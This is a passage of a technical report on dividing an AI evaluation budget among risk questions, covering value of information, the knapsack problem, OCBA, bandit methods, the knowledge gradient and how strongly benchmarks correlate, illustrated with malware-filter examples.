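Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the nonconcavity depends on how one measures the amount of information. He uses the expected divergence between posterior and prior. One example is the expected reduction in entropy, which the Forecasting Research Institute also used to score informativeness. With this kind of measure, and assuming the decision maker gets the most useful evidence for any given amount of information, the value of information is concave and even a small amount is worth something.

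The proof relies on randomising. A decision maker whose budget covers half of a large study can run the whole study with probability one half, and so get at least half of its value. Whitmeyer shows that if someone instead picks the least useful evidence of each amount, the first small amount is worthless for almost every prior.

Every run of the malware test gives the same kind of evidence, so the institute can't choose a rarer and more decisive kind. But a one-in-sixteen chance of a 16-run study would be worth about $15,700 to it, compared with $10 for a certain single run. Sixteen institutes with one run each could get the same average value by pooling their runs on one question. A single institute also pools its runs, without a lottery, when it concentrates its budget on one of several questions.

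However, the reduction in entropy is a poor guide to dividing the runs. In the running example, n runs on a question reduce entropy by ½ ln(1 + n/16) on average. Because this function is concave, spreading the runs reduces entropy more than concentrating them. Four runs on each question reduce it by 0.446 in total, while sixteen on one question reduce it by 0.347. An institute that maximised the reduction in entropy would therefore spread its runs, although that plan is worth $79,000 and concentrating them is worth $251,000.

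### Where one-step allocation fails

Bikhchandani and Mamer explain that dividing a budget in advance among independent projects is simpler when each further run on a question adds less value than the one before. The institute can then assign runs one at a time, each to the question where it adds the most, and end up with the best plan. If the value curve is S-shaped, this procedure can produce a plan that is far from the best.

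In the running example, one-step allocation can't rank the questions, since the first run on each is worth $10. It does worse when the questions differ. Suppose the institute adds a fifth question about a minor filter, whose net benefit has a prior mean of minus $100,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000, and each run on it has an error of $100,000. The first run on the minor filter is worth about $2,500, so one-step allocation tests it before the malware filter. Later runs on it add less, but even the sixteenth adds $44, more than the $10 from a first run on any other question. If the institute plans in advance, all sixteen runs therefore go to the minor filter, where they are worth $7,600 in total. If it looked at the results between runs, some runs would go to other questions, but only once the minor filter's results were clear enough that another run on it was worth less than $10.

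The performance guarantee for the knowledge gradient, the score that one-step allocation uses, does not cover this case. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) derives the guarantee by assuming that the value of information is submodular, meaning that a run adds less value when the evaluator already has more evidence. The running example violates this assumption, because a run adds $10 of value when there is no earlier evidence and $21,300 after seven earlier runs.

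### Scoring by the best average value

Frazier and Powell proposed a fix in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*. For each question, the evaluator divides the value of n further runs by n, for every n the budget allows, and uses the highest result as the score. This rule, called KG(*), gives the minor filter a score of $2,500, at n = 1, and the malware filter a score of $15,700, at n = 16. Without the budget limit, the malware filter's average value per run would peak at n = 17, but it is nearly flat from 16 to 18.

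*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) explains that the evaluator does one run on the chosen question, updates its beliefs and recalculates all the scores, rather than committing to the n runs that the best score assumes. The paper also suggests detecting an S-curve by comparing the value of one run with that of two. The comparison should use the average value per run, because two runs are never worth less than one in total. If the average rises, as it does here from $10 to $640, the one-step score gives little guidance.

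After the first run on the malware filter, 15 runs are left and an untested question has a score of about $15,600. If the first run returns plus $31 million, one standard deviation above expectation, the filter's posterior mean rises to minus $7.6 million and its score to about $28,400, so the institute keeps testing it. If the run returns minus $51 million, the mean falls to minus $12.4 million and the score to about $5,300, so the institute switches to an untested question. The first run was almost certain not to change the decision about the filter, but it can still change where the next 15 runs go. One-step allocation does not count this benefit.

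KG(*) is still an approximation, because it scores each study as if the evaluator will finish it at a fixed size, although the evaluator can abandon it after bad early results. *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a summary by Powell's group of its own papers, reports that the rule works well when the S-curve effect is strong.

### Choosing study sizes as a knapsack problem

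An institute that has to fix its plan in advance can find the best one exactly. Let Vᵢ(nᵢ) be the value of nᵢ runs on question i, cᵢ the cost of each run and B the budget. The institute chooses the study sizes to maximise

V₁(n₁) + V₂(n₂) + … subject to c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … ≤ B.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. Here, each item is a study of a particular size, and the institute can choose at most one study per question.

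A computer can solve it one question at a time. Write Fⱼ(b) for the highest value obtainable from the first j questions with a budget of b. If every run costs one unit, then

Fⱼ(b) = max over n from 0 to b of [Vⱼ(n) + Fⱼ₋₁(b − n)].

For each possible study size for question j, the computer adds the value of that study to the best value obtainable by using the remaining runs on the earlier questions. One hundred runs can be divided among 20 questions in more than 10²¹ ways, but this method needs only about 100,000 additions. It works for curves of any shape, as long as the questions are independent and the total value is the sum of their separate values.

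Filling the budget with the studies that have the best average value is quicker but can leave a few runs that are hard to use well. With 20 runs in the running example, this method would put 17 on one question and the last three on another, for a total value of $275,000. The knapsack solution puts all 20 on one question and is worth $310,000.

A knapsack plan, like any fixed plan, can't respond to results. Suppose instead that the institute spends eight runs on the malware filter and then checks the results. If the posterior mean is within $6.5 million of zero, the decision is still in doubt, and the institute spends the remaining eight runs on the same filter. Otherwise it spends them on another question. This policy switches questions about 73% of the time and is worth about $313,000, a quarter more than the best fixed plan. The difference, $62,000, is the most the institute should be willing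 to pay for the ability to look once and switch.

The best adaptive plan also may not begin the way the best fixed plan does. If evaluators don't check the results halfway through, eight runs on each of two questions are worth only $195,000, so a planner using a knapsack calculation would reject that split.

### When the first runs are worth the most

There is less reason to concentrate runs on one question when the questions are already close to their decision thresholds. Suppose the prior mean for each of the four filters is minus $1 million instead of minus $10 million, with the same standard deviation of $10 million. A single run that returns more than $16 million is then enough to change the decision. The first run is worth $549,000 and the second adds $341,000, so additional runs add less value from the start. Four runs on each question are worth $5.3 million in total, while sixteen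 on one are worth $2.3 million. The institute should now spread its runs evenly, and it can find that plan by assigning runs one at a time according to their immediate value.

If only the malware filter is close to the threshold and the other three stay at minus $10 million, the best fixed plan puts all sixteen runs on the malware filter. One-step allocation also starts there, because the malware filter has a score of $549,000 and the other three have scores of $10 each.

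Evidence that can settle a question by itself also favours spreading runs across several questions, as in Chade and Schlee's example of the rare but conclusive signal. Some AI evaluations can provide such evidence because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, a success proves that the system has the capability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and each run has an independent 10% chance of exposing the ability if it exists and never gives a false alarm. Finding it would lead the institute to add a safeguard with a net benefit of $5 million. The first run is worth 5% × 10% × $5 million, or $25,000, the second is worth $22,500, and each later run is worth a tenth less than the one before. If there are four such abilities, four runs on each are worth $344,000 in total, compared with $204,000 for sixteen runs on one.

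The institute should therefore consider what a run could show before dividing the budget. A noisy measurement of a safeguard's net benefit may need many repetitions before it can change a decision, while a search for a first demonstration of a dangerous ability can justify testing for many risks briefly.

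## Ranking and selection: finding the best of several candidates

A developer might have four versions of a malware filter and be able to deploy only one. Statisticians call the problem of choosing the best of several candidates ranking and selection. The evaluator wants the candidate with the highest mean, but can only estimate the means from noisy runs. *Review on ranking and selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) traces the problem to agricultural and clinical trials around 1950, when researchers who had shown that several grains or drugs differed wanted to know which was best.

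### Two measures of success

The probability of correct selection is the chance that the chosen candidate is the best one. The expected opportunity cost is the average amount by which the chosen candidate falls short of the best. *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization* (He, Chick and Chen) gives an example in which the two measures favor different options. Someone who is wrong 99% of the time and loses $1 per mistake loses 99 cents on average, while someone who is wrong 1% of the time and loses $1,000 per mistake loses $10 on average.

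The two measures can lead to different choices from the same evidence. *A Review of Static and Dynamic Optimization for Ranking and Selection* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes three independent candidates. Candidate A is worth either 2.5 or −3, B is worth 2 or −2, and C is worth 1 or −1, all with even odds. A is the best half the time, and B and C are each the best a quarter of the time, so choosing A has the highest probability of being correct. But A is worth −0.25 on average and the other two are worth zero, so choosing B or C has a lower expected opportunity cost.

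An evaluator who cares about consequences should normally use the expected opportunity cost. Averaged over the prior, the value of perfect information equals the value of the evidence plus the expected opportunity cost that remains after it, so minimising the expected opportunity cost maximises the value of the evidence.

### Fixed precision and fixed budget

A fixed-precision procedure keeps testing until it can guarantee, for example, a 95% probability of correct selection. No finite number of runs can guarantee this for every possible set of means, because the top two candidates might be almost equal. The usual solution is an indifference zone, a difference δ too small to matter. The guarantee then applies only if the best candidate leads by at least δ. With two candidates and a run error of standard deviation σ, each needs about

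n = 2 (1.645 σ/δ)²

runs for 95%. A pass-or-fail test has a σ of about 0.5, so detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 540 runs per candidate, and detecting one point takes about 13,500.

When several candidates are within δ of the best, the evaluator would accept any of them. Hong and colleagues point out that a procedure with the indifference-zone guarantee can select one of these candidates with less than the promised probability. Peng and colleagues add that such procedures tend to use more runs than necessary because they guard against the worst case.

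A fixed-budget procedure instead makes the best choice it can with a given number of runs, usually without a guarantee. It suits an institute that has a fixed amount of money or a few weeks of access to a model.

### Optimal computing budget allocation

Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published in 2000, is a well-known fixed-budget method. Let b be the best candidate, δᵢ the gap between its mean and that of candidate i, σᵢ the noise in a run on i, and nᵢ the number of runs on i. The difference between the average results for b and i is normal, with mean δᵢ and variance

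vᵢ = σ_b²/n_b + σᵢ²/nᵢ.

Candidate i therefore looks better than b with probability Φ(−δᵢ/√vᵢ). Summing these probabilities over every candidate except b gives an upper bound on the chance of a wrong selection, and OCBA allocates the budget to minimize this bound.

One more run on candidate i reduces vᵢ by about σᵢ²/nᵢ², while one more run on b reduces every vᵢ by about σ_b²/n_b². Write hᵢ for the amount by which the bound falls per unit of reduction in vᵢ. In the best allocation, an extra run has the same benefit λ wherever it goes, so hᵢσᵢ²/nᵢ² = λ for each i, and σ_b²/n_b² times the sum of the hᵢ is also λ. Substituting the first condition into the second gives the runs for the best candidate:

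n_b = σ_b √(Σ nᵢ²/σᵢ²), summing over the other candidates.

To divide runs among the others, OCBA uses the fact that Φ(−x) falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). With a large budget, nearly all of the error comes from the comparison with the smallest δᵢ²/vᵢ, so the allocation should make these ratios equal. If b gets many more runs than any other candidate, vᵢ is close to σᵢ²/nᵢ, and equal ratios require

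nᵢ proportional to (σᵢ/δᵢ)².

Suppose the four malware filters block 60%, 55%, 50% and 40% of harmful requests, and runs on them are equally noisy. The other three filters trail the best by 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, so they should get runs in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1. On the same scale, the best gets √(16² + 4² + 1²), or about 16.5. The shares are about 44%, 43%, 11% and 3%, so most of the testing goes to the two filters that are hardest to tell apart.

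In this example the best filter gets barely more runs than the runner-up, so the approximation in the last step is rough. *On the Convergence of Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (Li and Gao, 2021) also gives the exact condition, which keeps both terms of vᵢ and leads to shares of about 46%, 46%, 7% and 1%. To reach a very small error probability, OCBA needs 6% more runs than the exact shares, and an equal split needs 73% more runs than OCBA.

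### Small budgets and sequential allocation

OCBA's advantage over an equal split depends on the budget. With 4,000 runs and a σ of 0.5, an equal split picks the wrong filter 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for OCBA. With 1,000 runs, OCBA still has the lower error rate, at 11% compared with 14%, but its expected opportunity cost is higher, at 1.0 percentage point of blocked requests compared with 0.7. OCBA gives the weakest filter only 27 of the 1,000 runs, so that filter has a 2% chance of ranking first by luck, and it is 20 points worse than the best one.

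Peng and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation with ten candidates whose means were one unit apart and whose runs had a standard deviation of six. They calculated the exact large-budget shares from the true means, which no real evaluator would know. Dividing the runs by these shares still identified the best candidate less often than dividing them equally, until the budget reached about 400 runs.

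The sequential version did best at every budget tested, although it had to estimate the means and variances from the runs. It starts with an equal number of runs on each candidate, ten in the simulation. It then calculates each candidate's target share of the runs as if the estimates were correct, does one run on the candidate furthest below its target, updates the estimates and repeats. If the weakest filter does well by luck in its first runs, its estimated gap from the best shrinks, so it gets more runs, which will probably correct the estimate.

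Li and Gao prove that, as the budget grows, the sequential algorithm's choice converges to the best candidate and its shares converge to those OCBA prescribes. They also derive an exponential rate at which the probability of error falls. The proofs assume normal errors with known variances and no ties. The results describe the algorithm's long-run behavior, and an unlucky start can affect it for a long time before then. If the best filter does badly in its first ten runs, its estimated gap is large, so the algorithm is slow to test it again.

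He and colleagues adapted the method to the expected opportunity cost. Their procedure sums σf(−δ/σ) over the current leader's comparisons with each rival, where f is the function in the formula for V(n), δ is now the estimated gap, and σ is its standard error. It estimates how much a few more runs on each candidate would reduce this sum, then tests the candidates with the largest reductions. The knowledge gradient also aims to improve the value of the final choice, but Peng and colleagues note that in the long run it gives the best candidate too few runs.

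### Best-arm bandits and successive halving

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name best-arm identification, which comes from the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the standard bandit problem, the payout of every pull matters, as in a clinical trial where each observation is a patient, whereas in best-arm identification only the final choice matters. When Li and Gao modify OCBA to lose as little as possible during testing, the algorithm tests the apparent best candidate almost all the time, and its probability of a wrong final choice falls only polynomially with the budget instead of exponentially. An AI evaluation in a secure test environment is normally a best-arm identification problem, because testing a bad filter there harms nobody.

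The simplest best-arm methods eliminate candidates in rounds. For K candidates, Sequential Halving (also called successive halving) divides the budget equally over log₂K rounds, rounded up (*BARS*, 2026). In each round it splits the runs equally among the remaining candidates and keeps the better half. With four filters and 1,000 runs, it tests each filter 125 times, then each of the two finalists 250 more times. If the best two survive, each gets 37.5% of the runs and each of the others gets 12.5%. These shares are not far from OCBA's, although Sequential Halving never estimates a gap or a variance. Successive Rejects drops one candidate at a time instead. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes it as still competitive with more recent methods.

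UCB-E, another best-arm method, repeatedly tests the candidate with the highest value of

average result + √(a/n),

where n is the number of runs on that candidate so far and a is a constant that the evaluator sets. A candidate gets tested if it looks good or if it has had few runs. For scores between 0 and 1, the probability of a wrong choice after T runs on m candidates is at most 2Tm e^(−(T − m)/(18H)), if a has the right value. H is the sum of 1/δᵢ² over the candidates other than the best, and it measures how hard the problem is. A candidate that trails by one point adds as much to H as a hundred candidates that trail by ten.

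The right value of a depends on H, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. The bound is also very loose. For the four filters, H is 525, and the bound guarantees an error below 5% only with about 161,000 runs, but an equal split achieves this with about 2,200. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Box Thirding* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that when the distribution of results is unknown, no algorithm can make the error fall faster than a certain exponential rate, and that rate slows as the number of candidates grows.

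### Choosing among language models

Evaluators have tested these methods on large language models (LLMs), mostly by replaying existing benchmark results. In these studies, each candidate is a model or a prompt, and a run is its answer to one question. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) applied UCB-E to six data sets with 103 to 205 candidates each. They report finding a top candidate with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. On one version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, their methods always found a top model among 153 after 8% of the possible runs, while non-adaptive methods needed 80% to 90%. Testing all the models fully would have cost almost $800.

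"Always" here means in all 50 repetitions, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Zhou and colleagues also counted a choice as correct if it was very close to the best or not significantly different from it. The theoretical bound on the error exceeds 100% for all six data sets, even if the budget covers every possible run, so the evidence for the savings is empirical.

They also tried to save runs by using a statistical model to predict the missing results, since models that do well on one question tend to do well on similar ones. This saved about another 10% of the full budget on the hardest data sets but used an extra 2% to 3% on easy ones.

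Predictions can also mislead. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) found that treating predicted scores as real ones gave the worst results of any method they tried. Their method, PULSE, uses each new real score to measure the error in the predictions and correct the average, so the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true scores, an ideally tuned correction reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of at least ρ², so a correlation of 0.6 would remove at least 36%. Over 500 repetitions, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. The full tests covered about 2,200 models, with a budget of 540,800 runs, or about 2% of all the combinations on the larger benchmark.

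When answers need human scoring, the evaluator can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which questions to score. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) reports finding the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method, across 23 data sets. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026), which handles questions that arrive one at a time, reports savings of up to 71.67%. Both results are for identifying the best model 100% of the time in the experiments.

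Adaptive testing can make comparisons unfair if models answer different questions, since a model that has answered only the first few may look weak because those were hard. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate question difficulty and model quality together, then compare all models on the same set of questions. Their allocation rule for human evaluators picks the next model with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. Weak models keep some chance of being tested, which guarantees that the estimated ranking eventually becomes correct.

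Most of these methods treat every run as equally expensive, although a large model can cost far more to query than a small one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) accounts for these costs when evaluators compare answers from two models at a time. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) accounts for them using an index for each model.

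Savings in AI risk evaluation are likely to be smaller than these. The benchmarks had a hundred or more candidates, many clearly worse than the best. Most of the savings came from dropping those candidates early, which an institute with only four risk questions has little opportunity to do.

### Comparing each risk with a threshold

The institute also makes a separate decision about each of the four safeguards, so it can add all of them or none. Knowing which safeguard is best would help it decide which to add first, but not how many to add.

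A small change to OCBA gives a rule for such decisions. Let dᵢ be the distance between the mean of question i and its threshold. The threshold is a known number, so it contributes no noise, and the term σ_b²/n_b disappears from vᵢ. The probability of putting question i on the wrong side is Φ(−dᵢ√nᵢ/σᵢ). For a large budget, the best allocation again makes these errors fall at the same rate, which requires

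nᵢ proportional to (σᵢ/dᵢ)².

Suppose now that each of the four filters addresses a different risk and is worth adding if it blocks more than 45% of harmful requests. Their true rates are still 60%, 55%, 50% and 40%, so their distances from the 45% threshold are 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The table shows how three ways of dividing 1,000 runs perform on both problems, assuming σ = 0.5.

| Allocation | Shares for the 60%, 55%, 50% and 40% filters | Chance of picking the wrong filter as best | Chance of misjudging at least one filter against 45% |
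|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 14% | 11% |
| OCBA | 44%, 43%, 11%, 3% | 11% | 41% |
| Threshold rule | 5%, 11%, 42%, 42% | 30% | 8% |

OCBA gives 87% of the runs to the two strongest filters, which are both clearly worth adding, while the threshold rule gives 85% to the two weakest, which may or may not be worth adding. Each rule does much worse than an equal split on the problem it was not designed for, so an evaluator who is unsure which problem applies would do better to split the runs equally.

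The threshold rule also has a serious flaw in that it does not account for how much a mistake would matter. If the weakest filter blocked 44.9% of requests instead of 40%, the rule would give it 99.9% of the runs, although a wrong decision about it would hardly matter. The institute can limit this problem with an indifference zone, which treats any distance below two percentage points as two points. That filter's share then falls to 82%. The rule also does not account for the size of the stakes, because raising them from millions of dollars to billions multiplies a question's σᵢ and dᵢ by the same factor and leaves its share unchanged.

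In the running example, the institute doesn't know the true distances and would have to start from its prior means, which are all $10 million below the threshold. The noise is also the same for every question, so the threshold rule gives each question four runs, although putting all 16 on one question is worth about three times as much. The rule assumes a budget large enough to make errors rare, but here (σ/d)² is 16, so a single question would need all 16 runs to bring the standard error of its average down to $10 million, the distance from the threshold. With a budget this small, the institute should solve the knapsack problem instead.

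## The knowledge gradient: learning about several questions from one test

The allocation rules so far treat a run on one risk question as uninformative about the others. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also better than expected at planning fraud. If the institute can say how strongly its questions are related, it can use one run to update its estimates for all of them.

One-step allocation scores each candidate by its knowledge gradient, which is the value of information from one more run. When beliefs about the candidates are independent, a run changes only the estimate for the candidate it tests. The knowledge gradient is then V(1), the value formula with n = 1, using the distance to either the fixed threshold or the best rival.

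### How one run moves every estimate

With correlated beliefs, the evaluator needs a mean μᵢ for each candidate and a table of covariances Σ. The entry Σᵢₓ is the correlation between candidates i and x multiplied by their two standard deviations, and Σₓₓ is the variance of x. Let λ be the variance of the error in a run on x. Before the run, the evaluator expects a result of μₓ, with a standard deviation of √(Σₓₓ + λ). Write Z for the surprise, which is the gap between the actual and expected results measured in those standard deviations. By Bayes' rule, the run changes every mean at once:

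new μᵢ = μᵢ + bᵢZ, where bᵢ = Σᵢₓ/√(Σₓₓ + λ).

Each covariance Σᵢⱼ falls by bᵢbⱼ, whatever the test result. If the other candidates have the same standard deviation as x and a correlation of 0.8 with it, their estimates move 0.8 times as far as the estimate for x.

Before the run, Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each candidate's next mean is a straight line in Z, with intercept μᵢ and slope bᵢ. An evaluator who must pick one candidate will pick the one whose line is highest at the observed Z, so the knowledge gradient is the height of the highest line, averaged over Z, minus the highest current mean.

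### Computing the average of the highest line

Frazier, Powell and Dayanik, in the online supplement to their 2009 paper *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs*, explain how to find the highest line for every value of Z in a single pass. Suppose a developer can add at most one of three malware filters. Filters A and B both scan the user's request, so their net benefits have a correlation of 0.8. Filter C scans the model's answer and is most useful when attackers disguise their requests, which defeats A and B, so it has a correlation of −0.4 with each of them. Each prior has a standard deviation of $10 million, and a run has an error of about $17 million (a variance of 300), so the tested filter's slope is 100/√400, or 5. If the developer tests A, the four lines, in millions of dollars, are:

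- no filter: 0
- filter A: −1 + 5Z
- filter B: −3 + 4Z
- filter C: −2 − 2Z

The algorithm first sorts the lines by slope, which gives the order C, "no filter", B, A. If two lines had the same slope, it would keep only the higher one. It then adds the lines one at a time and calculates where each new line crosses the previous one. C crosses "no filter" at Z = −1, and "no filter" crosses B at Z = 0.75. A crosses B at Z = −2, so A is above B by the time B rises above "no filter". B is therefore never the highest line, and the algorithm drops it. The algorithm then compares A with "no filter", and they cross at Z = 0.2.

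The developer will therefore choose C if Z is below −1, A if Z is above 0.2, and no filter in between. At each crossing point c, the highest line bends upwards, and the bend adds the change in slope times f(−|c|) to the average, where f is the function from the value formula. The total is

2 f(−1) + 5 f(−0.2) = 0.17 + 1.53 = 1.70,

so testing A is worth $1.70 million. An evaluator who assumed independence would get $1.53 million, because they would miss that a bad enough result for A makes C worth adding.

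By the same method, testing C is worth $1.55 million and testing B $1.32 million, compared with $1.15 million and $0.84 million under independence. Most of the value of testing B comes from the chance that the result will lead the developer to choose A.

For M candidates, sorting takes about M log M steps. The pass through the sorted lines takes at most about 2M more, because each line enters the list once and leaves it at most once. The evaluator repeats this for each candidate the next run could test, so the total is about M² log M steps, which is trivial for four candidates and about ten million for a thousand. A thousand candidates also require storing a million covariances. *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* (2015) describes an alternative in which each candidate's value is modeled as a weighted sum of known features, so the evaluator only has to learn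 the weights.

### What the proofs guarantee

When one run remains, the knowledge gradient makes the best choice by definition. Frazier and colleagues prove that the method finds the best candidate as the number of runs grows without limit. Repeatedly testing one candidate reduces the value of testing it again towards zero, so a candidate that is still worth testing eventually gets the highest score.

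They warn that this second result is little evidence of good performance with a limited budget, since splitting the runs equally has the same property. The result is meant to rule out the method getting stuck on a few candidates forever. The knowledge gradient is the only method that has both properties and applies the same rule at every step, apart from versions of it that break ties differently.

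For N runs, the theorem limits the loss compared with the best possible policy to

(1/√(2π)) × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_{N−1}),

where Dₖ is the largest difference between two slopes that any single run could produce after k runs, and the evaluator uses the sequence of tests that makes the sum largest. This limit can be too loose to help. Suppose a developer must deploy exactly one of four independent filters, with the running example's priors and run errors and 16 runs. A run on an untested filter has a slope of 2.43, and some filter could remain untested throughout, so the bound is 15 × 2.43/2.51, or $14.5 million. Perfect information would be worth only $10.3 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

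### Separate decisions

The institute in the running example can add any combination of its four safeguards. It could treat this as a choice among 16 combinations, but with 20 safeguards there would be more than a million. It is easier to compare each safeguard's line with zero and add up the values:

Σᵢ |bᵢ| f(−|μᵢ|/|bᵢ|).

This needs no sorting. The proof that the method eventually settles every question carries over, because an unsettled question always keeps a positive score.

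The score still measures the value of only a single run, so including correlation does not fix the slow start of the value curve. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.8, the first run is worth about $10 for the question it tests, as before, plus about five cents for each of the other three. To compare larger studies, the institute has to replace bᵢ with sᵢ, the standard deviation of the change the whole study will make to question i's mean.

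Sixteen runs on the malware filter give it an s of 7.07, as before, and a value of $251,000. Each of the other three filters has an s of 0.8 × 7.07, or 5.66, and gains $87,600 without any runs of its own. The total value is about $514,000.

For four runs on each question, sᵢ² is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ(Σ + D)⁻¹Σ, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the error variance of each question's average result, here 1600/4 = 400. This makes every s equal to 6.31 and the value of each question about $152,000, or $606,000 in total. The ranking of the plans is therefore the reverse of the one for independent questions:

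| Allocation of 16 runs | Value if independent | Value with correlations of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 on one question | $251,000 | $514,000 |
| 8 on each of two | $195,000 | $574,000 |
| 4 on each of four | $79,000 | $606,000 |

Spreading the runs was a bad plan for independent questions because four runs left each question on the flat part of its value curve. With correlations of 0.8, the institute also learns about each question from the twelve runs on the others. The sixteen runs together give it as much information about each question as 10.6 direct runs would. That is past the eighth run, where the value curve stops steepening, so no question is left on the flat part.

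Spreading the runs also provides slightly more information overall. Each net benefit can be split into a part common to all four questions, with a variance of 80, and a part specific to that question, with a variance of 20. If all the runs test the malware filter, its specific part distorts the estimate of the common part, and more runs on the same filter can't remove the distortion. Testing four filters averages over four specific parts, which reduces the distortion. Concentrating the runs is therefore equivalent to 16 direct runs on one question and 7.5 on each of the others, or 38.6 in total (from unrounded figures), while the even split is equivalent to 42.3.

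The even split is better than a single study once the correlation exceeds about 0.52. If the correlation were exactly 1, the four questions would effectively be one question, and sixteen runs would be worth about $1 million however the institute divided them. The best allocation therefore depends on the correlation, which the institute has to estimate.

### How closely AI benchmarks are related

Most data on correlations comes from comparing many models' scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among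 eight benchmarks were positive.

These figures partly reflect AI progress over time. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so tests that cover many years of models correlate strongly even if they measure different abilities. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, which includes time-horizon results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). It also accepted pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98.

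An institute testing a new model usually also knows roughly how capable it is in general, and general capability accounts for much of the correlation between tests. Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into one index of general capability, and the median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.81, which is higher than the 0.73 that Epoch AI observed. The index is built from the same benchmarks, which inflates the 0.90, but the comparison suggests that benchmarks may have little in common beyond general capability. An institute that already knows a model's general capability may therefore learn little about the model's other results from a surprising result on one test.

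Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one ability that improves their performance on everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both cases. The post finds a weak second factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and treats it as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, the correlations depend on developers' choices, and a developer could break them by training a model specially for hacking or removing biology papers from its training data.

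### Predicting the scores of new models

Predictions for new models are a better test of whether the correlations are useful. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they had in common. The first was general capability, and the second separated types of task, such as coding from competition mathematics.

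They then predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only data on models released earlier, plus a few scores from the new model. The median error for a typical model was 9.2 percentage points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the prediction error, because the known scores were counted as predictions with zero error. Some models had little more than 20 scores, so nearly half of their errors were automatically zero when ten scores were known.

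The method was less reliable for models without a close counterpart in the data, and these may be the models that most need a risk evaluation. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested a similar problem within benchmarks by fitting prediction methods to weaker models' answers, then using them to estimate the scores of the strongest 30% of models from a small set of questions. All but one of the methods did worse than averaging each model's results on a random sample of questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, recommends checking such methods on unseen models and running a benchmark directly when predictions of its scores are unreliable.

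Even when scores on two tests are fairly strongly correlated, knowing one can leave a wide range of possible values for the other. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model's coding score predicts its science score only to within ±16 percentage points, with 95% probability. In general, a correlation of 0.72 reduces the standard deviation of the unknown score by 31%.

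### Safety benchmarks

Most of these benchmarks measure capabilities, and the evidence on safety benchmarks is less encouraging. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those intended to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly. Those intended to measure the same safety property, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. The paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. Even so, an institute can't assume that two tests with the same label are related.

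*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), however, cites earlier research that found strong correlations between safety scores and general capability. Both findings can be true if some safety tests mostly measure knowledge or reasoning, while others measure behaviour that developers set deliberately, such as how readily a model refuses.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how easily an evaluator could get a correlation wrong. Across its first seven models, the agent-safety benchmarks R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the first estimate runs from about −0.94 to +0.22, so seven models were too few to establish a trade-off. The interval for 18 models still runs from about −0.45 to +0.48. The paper also found a correlation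 of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but both tests score whether the model complies with harmful requests.

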